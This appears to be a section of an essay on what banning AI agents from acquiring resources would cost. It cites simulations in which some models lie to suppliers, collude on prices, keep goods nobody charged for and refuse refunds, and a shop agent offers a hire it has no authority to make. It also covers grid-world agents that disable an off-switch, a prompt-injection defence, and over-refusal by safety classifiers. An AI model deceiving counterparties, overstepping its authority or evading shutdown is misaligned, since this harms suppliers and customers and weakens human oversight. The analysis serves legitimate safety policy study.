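Andon Labs also looked for misconduct. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The table gives each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone, but some of the misconduct comes from the Arena, a version in which several agents compete at the same location.

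| Model | Average balance | Reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
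| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It falsely told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused, and the new supplier matched it. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

So part of these balances is money that agents took from suppliers by deception or from customers by refusing refunds. If the lie about sodas saved 35 cents on each of 1,000 cans, the agent gained $350 that the supplier lost. A fair estimate of the useful work a ban prevents would exclude that $350.

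GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, which suggests that the task doesn't require dishonesty. But a year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting those fees and the starting $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so an operator that looked only at profit would have little reason to prefer the honest model.

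A developer's earlier models are also a poor guide to how its next one will behave. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on Claude Opus 5 on collusion, which it considered about thirty times and rejected every time.

Collusion can fail even without a rule against it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

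An acquisition ban would prevent all this misconduct, but the shop would have to close because the agent could not buy stock. Narrower rules could deal with much of it. If the agent had to report every delivery and either pay for it or return it, GPT-6 Sol could not keep its free goods and Grok 4.7 could not hide its duplicates. Those goods are illicit positions, since the agent had no right to keep them. Lying about prices and price-fixing are different problems, because an agent can do either while buying only permitted stock.

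Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with business ideas and run them in the real world. In early December 2026 its site listed 15 businesses, including the Christmas-themed Santa Picked Up and a printer of funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. A ban would have saved that money. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are little evidence of what the businesses will eventually be worth, but they do show that permission to acquire things can have a negative value.

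### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and sold tungsten cubes well below cost because staff talked it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

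Claudius did this without being able to pay for anything itself, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying. The shop still improved under this rule, which is much stricter than a spending limit but looser than a ban. Anthropic changed many things at once and ran no comparison shop with a payment card, so the results can't show how much the human check reduced sales or prevented losses.

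Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar setup with seven real vending machines in company offices. AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering.

An AI supervisor was a weaker check on Claudius. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to be generous to customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

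A spending limit would have missed some mistakes, where the amount was small and the problem was what the agents were agreeing to. An employee proposed that the shop agree on January's onion price in advance. Seymour drafted a $260 contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

Claudius also tried to acquire a worker. When someone reported shoplifting, it asked that person to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down. A rule requiring a person to approve every hire would have stopped the offer without restricting the snack business.

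### Experiments with blocked routes and narrower permissions

A direct test of an acquisition ban would give the same agents the same jobs with and without the ability to acquire resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment is a rough substitute. Agents completed 98.9% of valid runs when the official route was open and 12.0% when it was blocked. None of the completions in the blocked runs came through an official procedure.

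The drop is only suggestive of how much useful work a broad ban would prevent, because the researchers designed the blocked tasks so that an agent could not finish them properly. Also, only two of the seven tasks were mainly about obtaining credits or computing power.

Task completion can also be a bad measure of useful work. GPT-5.5 counted as failing when it reported the budget shortfall instead of taking another team's credits, but in a real company someone could have read its report and released more money.

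Narrower restrictions can let agents do much more useful work than a broad ban would. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system that protects agents against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. CaMeL writes the plan from the user's request alone and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before the agent uses a tool, software checks whether the tool may receive that data. A hidden instruction in an invoice therefore can't redirect a payment to the attacker.

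On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the restricted system, CaMeL, completed 77% of tasks and an unrestricted one completed 84%. The restrictions therefore prevented about one in twelve of the tasks that could otherwise have succeeded. CaMeL controls where data goes but still lets an agent make purchases that the user requested, so this result applies to a targeted permission system and doesn't show how much work a full ban would prevent.

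Restrictions also prevent useful work when the software enforcing them mistakes a harmless action for a dangerous one. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use. It missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

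Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 300 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, about 70% of such tasks will include at least one false block. A block matters little when the agent can find another permitted way to continue, but it can cause a serious delay if the agent has to wait until morning for a person.

The 0.4% figure covers all kinds of actions, most of which probably acquire nothing. The rate for acquisitions alone could be much higher, since buying a server looks more suspicious than reading a file. A complete ban blocks every legitimate acquisition. The model itself may also be too cautious, as in Greenwood's small test, where most failures were refusals of requests the user had the authority to make.

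### Charging an agent for gains in power

In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent's gains in power without forbidding them. It measures power by how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which may be random and unrelated to its task. Before each action, the agent compares what it could achieve after that action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, and it loses points for the difference.

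In symbols, the agent's usual reward *R* becomes

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ* / *Z*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could then pursue extra goal *i*, and the sum runs over all the extra goals. The scaling factor *Z* is the total the agent could achieve on those goals if it did nothing. The developer chooses *λ* to set how strict the penalty is.

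Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Renting a server would raise those scores to 12 and 11. The changes add up to 3 and *Z* is 20, so the penalty is 0.15 × *λ*. If the server adds 0.1 to the reward for the agent's real task, renting it is worthwhile only when *λ* is below about 0.67. A much higher *λ* would work like a ban, and the agent might do nothing.

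The bars around each difference mean that the penalty counts losses of ability as well as gains. This mattered in the small grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tried the method. In one, the shortest path to the goal involved pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck forever. Agents with the penalty took a slightly longer path instead. In another, the agent could disable an off-switch before it took effect. Agents with the full penalty left the switch alone, but agents penalised only for losses disabled it, because staying in operation increased what they could do and so carried no penalty.

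Later that year, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game in which careless agents disrupt patterns of living cells. The agent needed only one randomly generated extra goal to complete its tasks with fewer side effects. Turner then studied why agents would seek power, which led to the 2021 theorem that Thorstad criticises.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could get around the method by building a second agent to act for it while its own measured abilities stayed about the same. This is a problem for any limit on what one agent holds, and it resembles splitting a $500 purchase among ten subagents.

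The formula would also be hard to apply to an agent with a web browser and a company's payment card. A computer can estimate what every action makes possible in a grid world, but nobody can do this reliably for every account an agent might open or every person it might hire.

Even a perfect calculation would measure what a resource lets the agent do, regardless of its purpose. Four servers for the charity's rent study would incur the same penalty as four identical servers for an agent's private use. The rent study might still go ahead because the servers increase the agent's task reward, but a shop's agent would be penalized whenever buying stock increased what it could do. A formula like this can narrow the ban by allowing valuable acquisitions, but the developer still has to decide which tasks deserve an exception.

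### Jobs that can wait for a person

How much a rule costs depends heavily on whether a person can obtain what the agent needs. If the vending agent orders stock twice a week and a person spends five minutes checking each order, the checks take less than nine hours a year. At $50 an hour, they cost about $430, or roughly 3% of GPT-6 Astra's $15,015 profit, while a complete ban would eliminate the whole profit.

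The shop can wait for approval because its agent can order before the shelves are empty. A researcher can often plan ahead too, by approving the servers and data for a study in one batch. Even an unexpected request may cause little delay if the agent can work on another part of the study in the meantime.

Waiting is worse for a cloud service. If demand triples for one hour at 3 a.m., approval at 9 a.m. comes after the customers have left. For that hour, a rule that requires approval has the same effect as a ban unless someone is on call or the company has approved spare capacity beforehand. The company could also pay for enough permanent capacity to cover the busiest hour of the year, but it would have far more servers than it usually needs.

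Delays matter more when work is fast. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Suppose a job takes a person 16 hours and an agent four. An eight-hour wait for approval lengthens the person's job by half and triples the agent's. If the agent has to wait twice, it takes 20 hours, longer than a person who didn't need approval.
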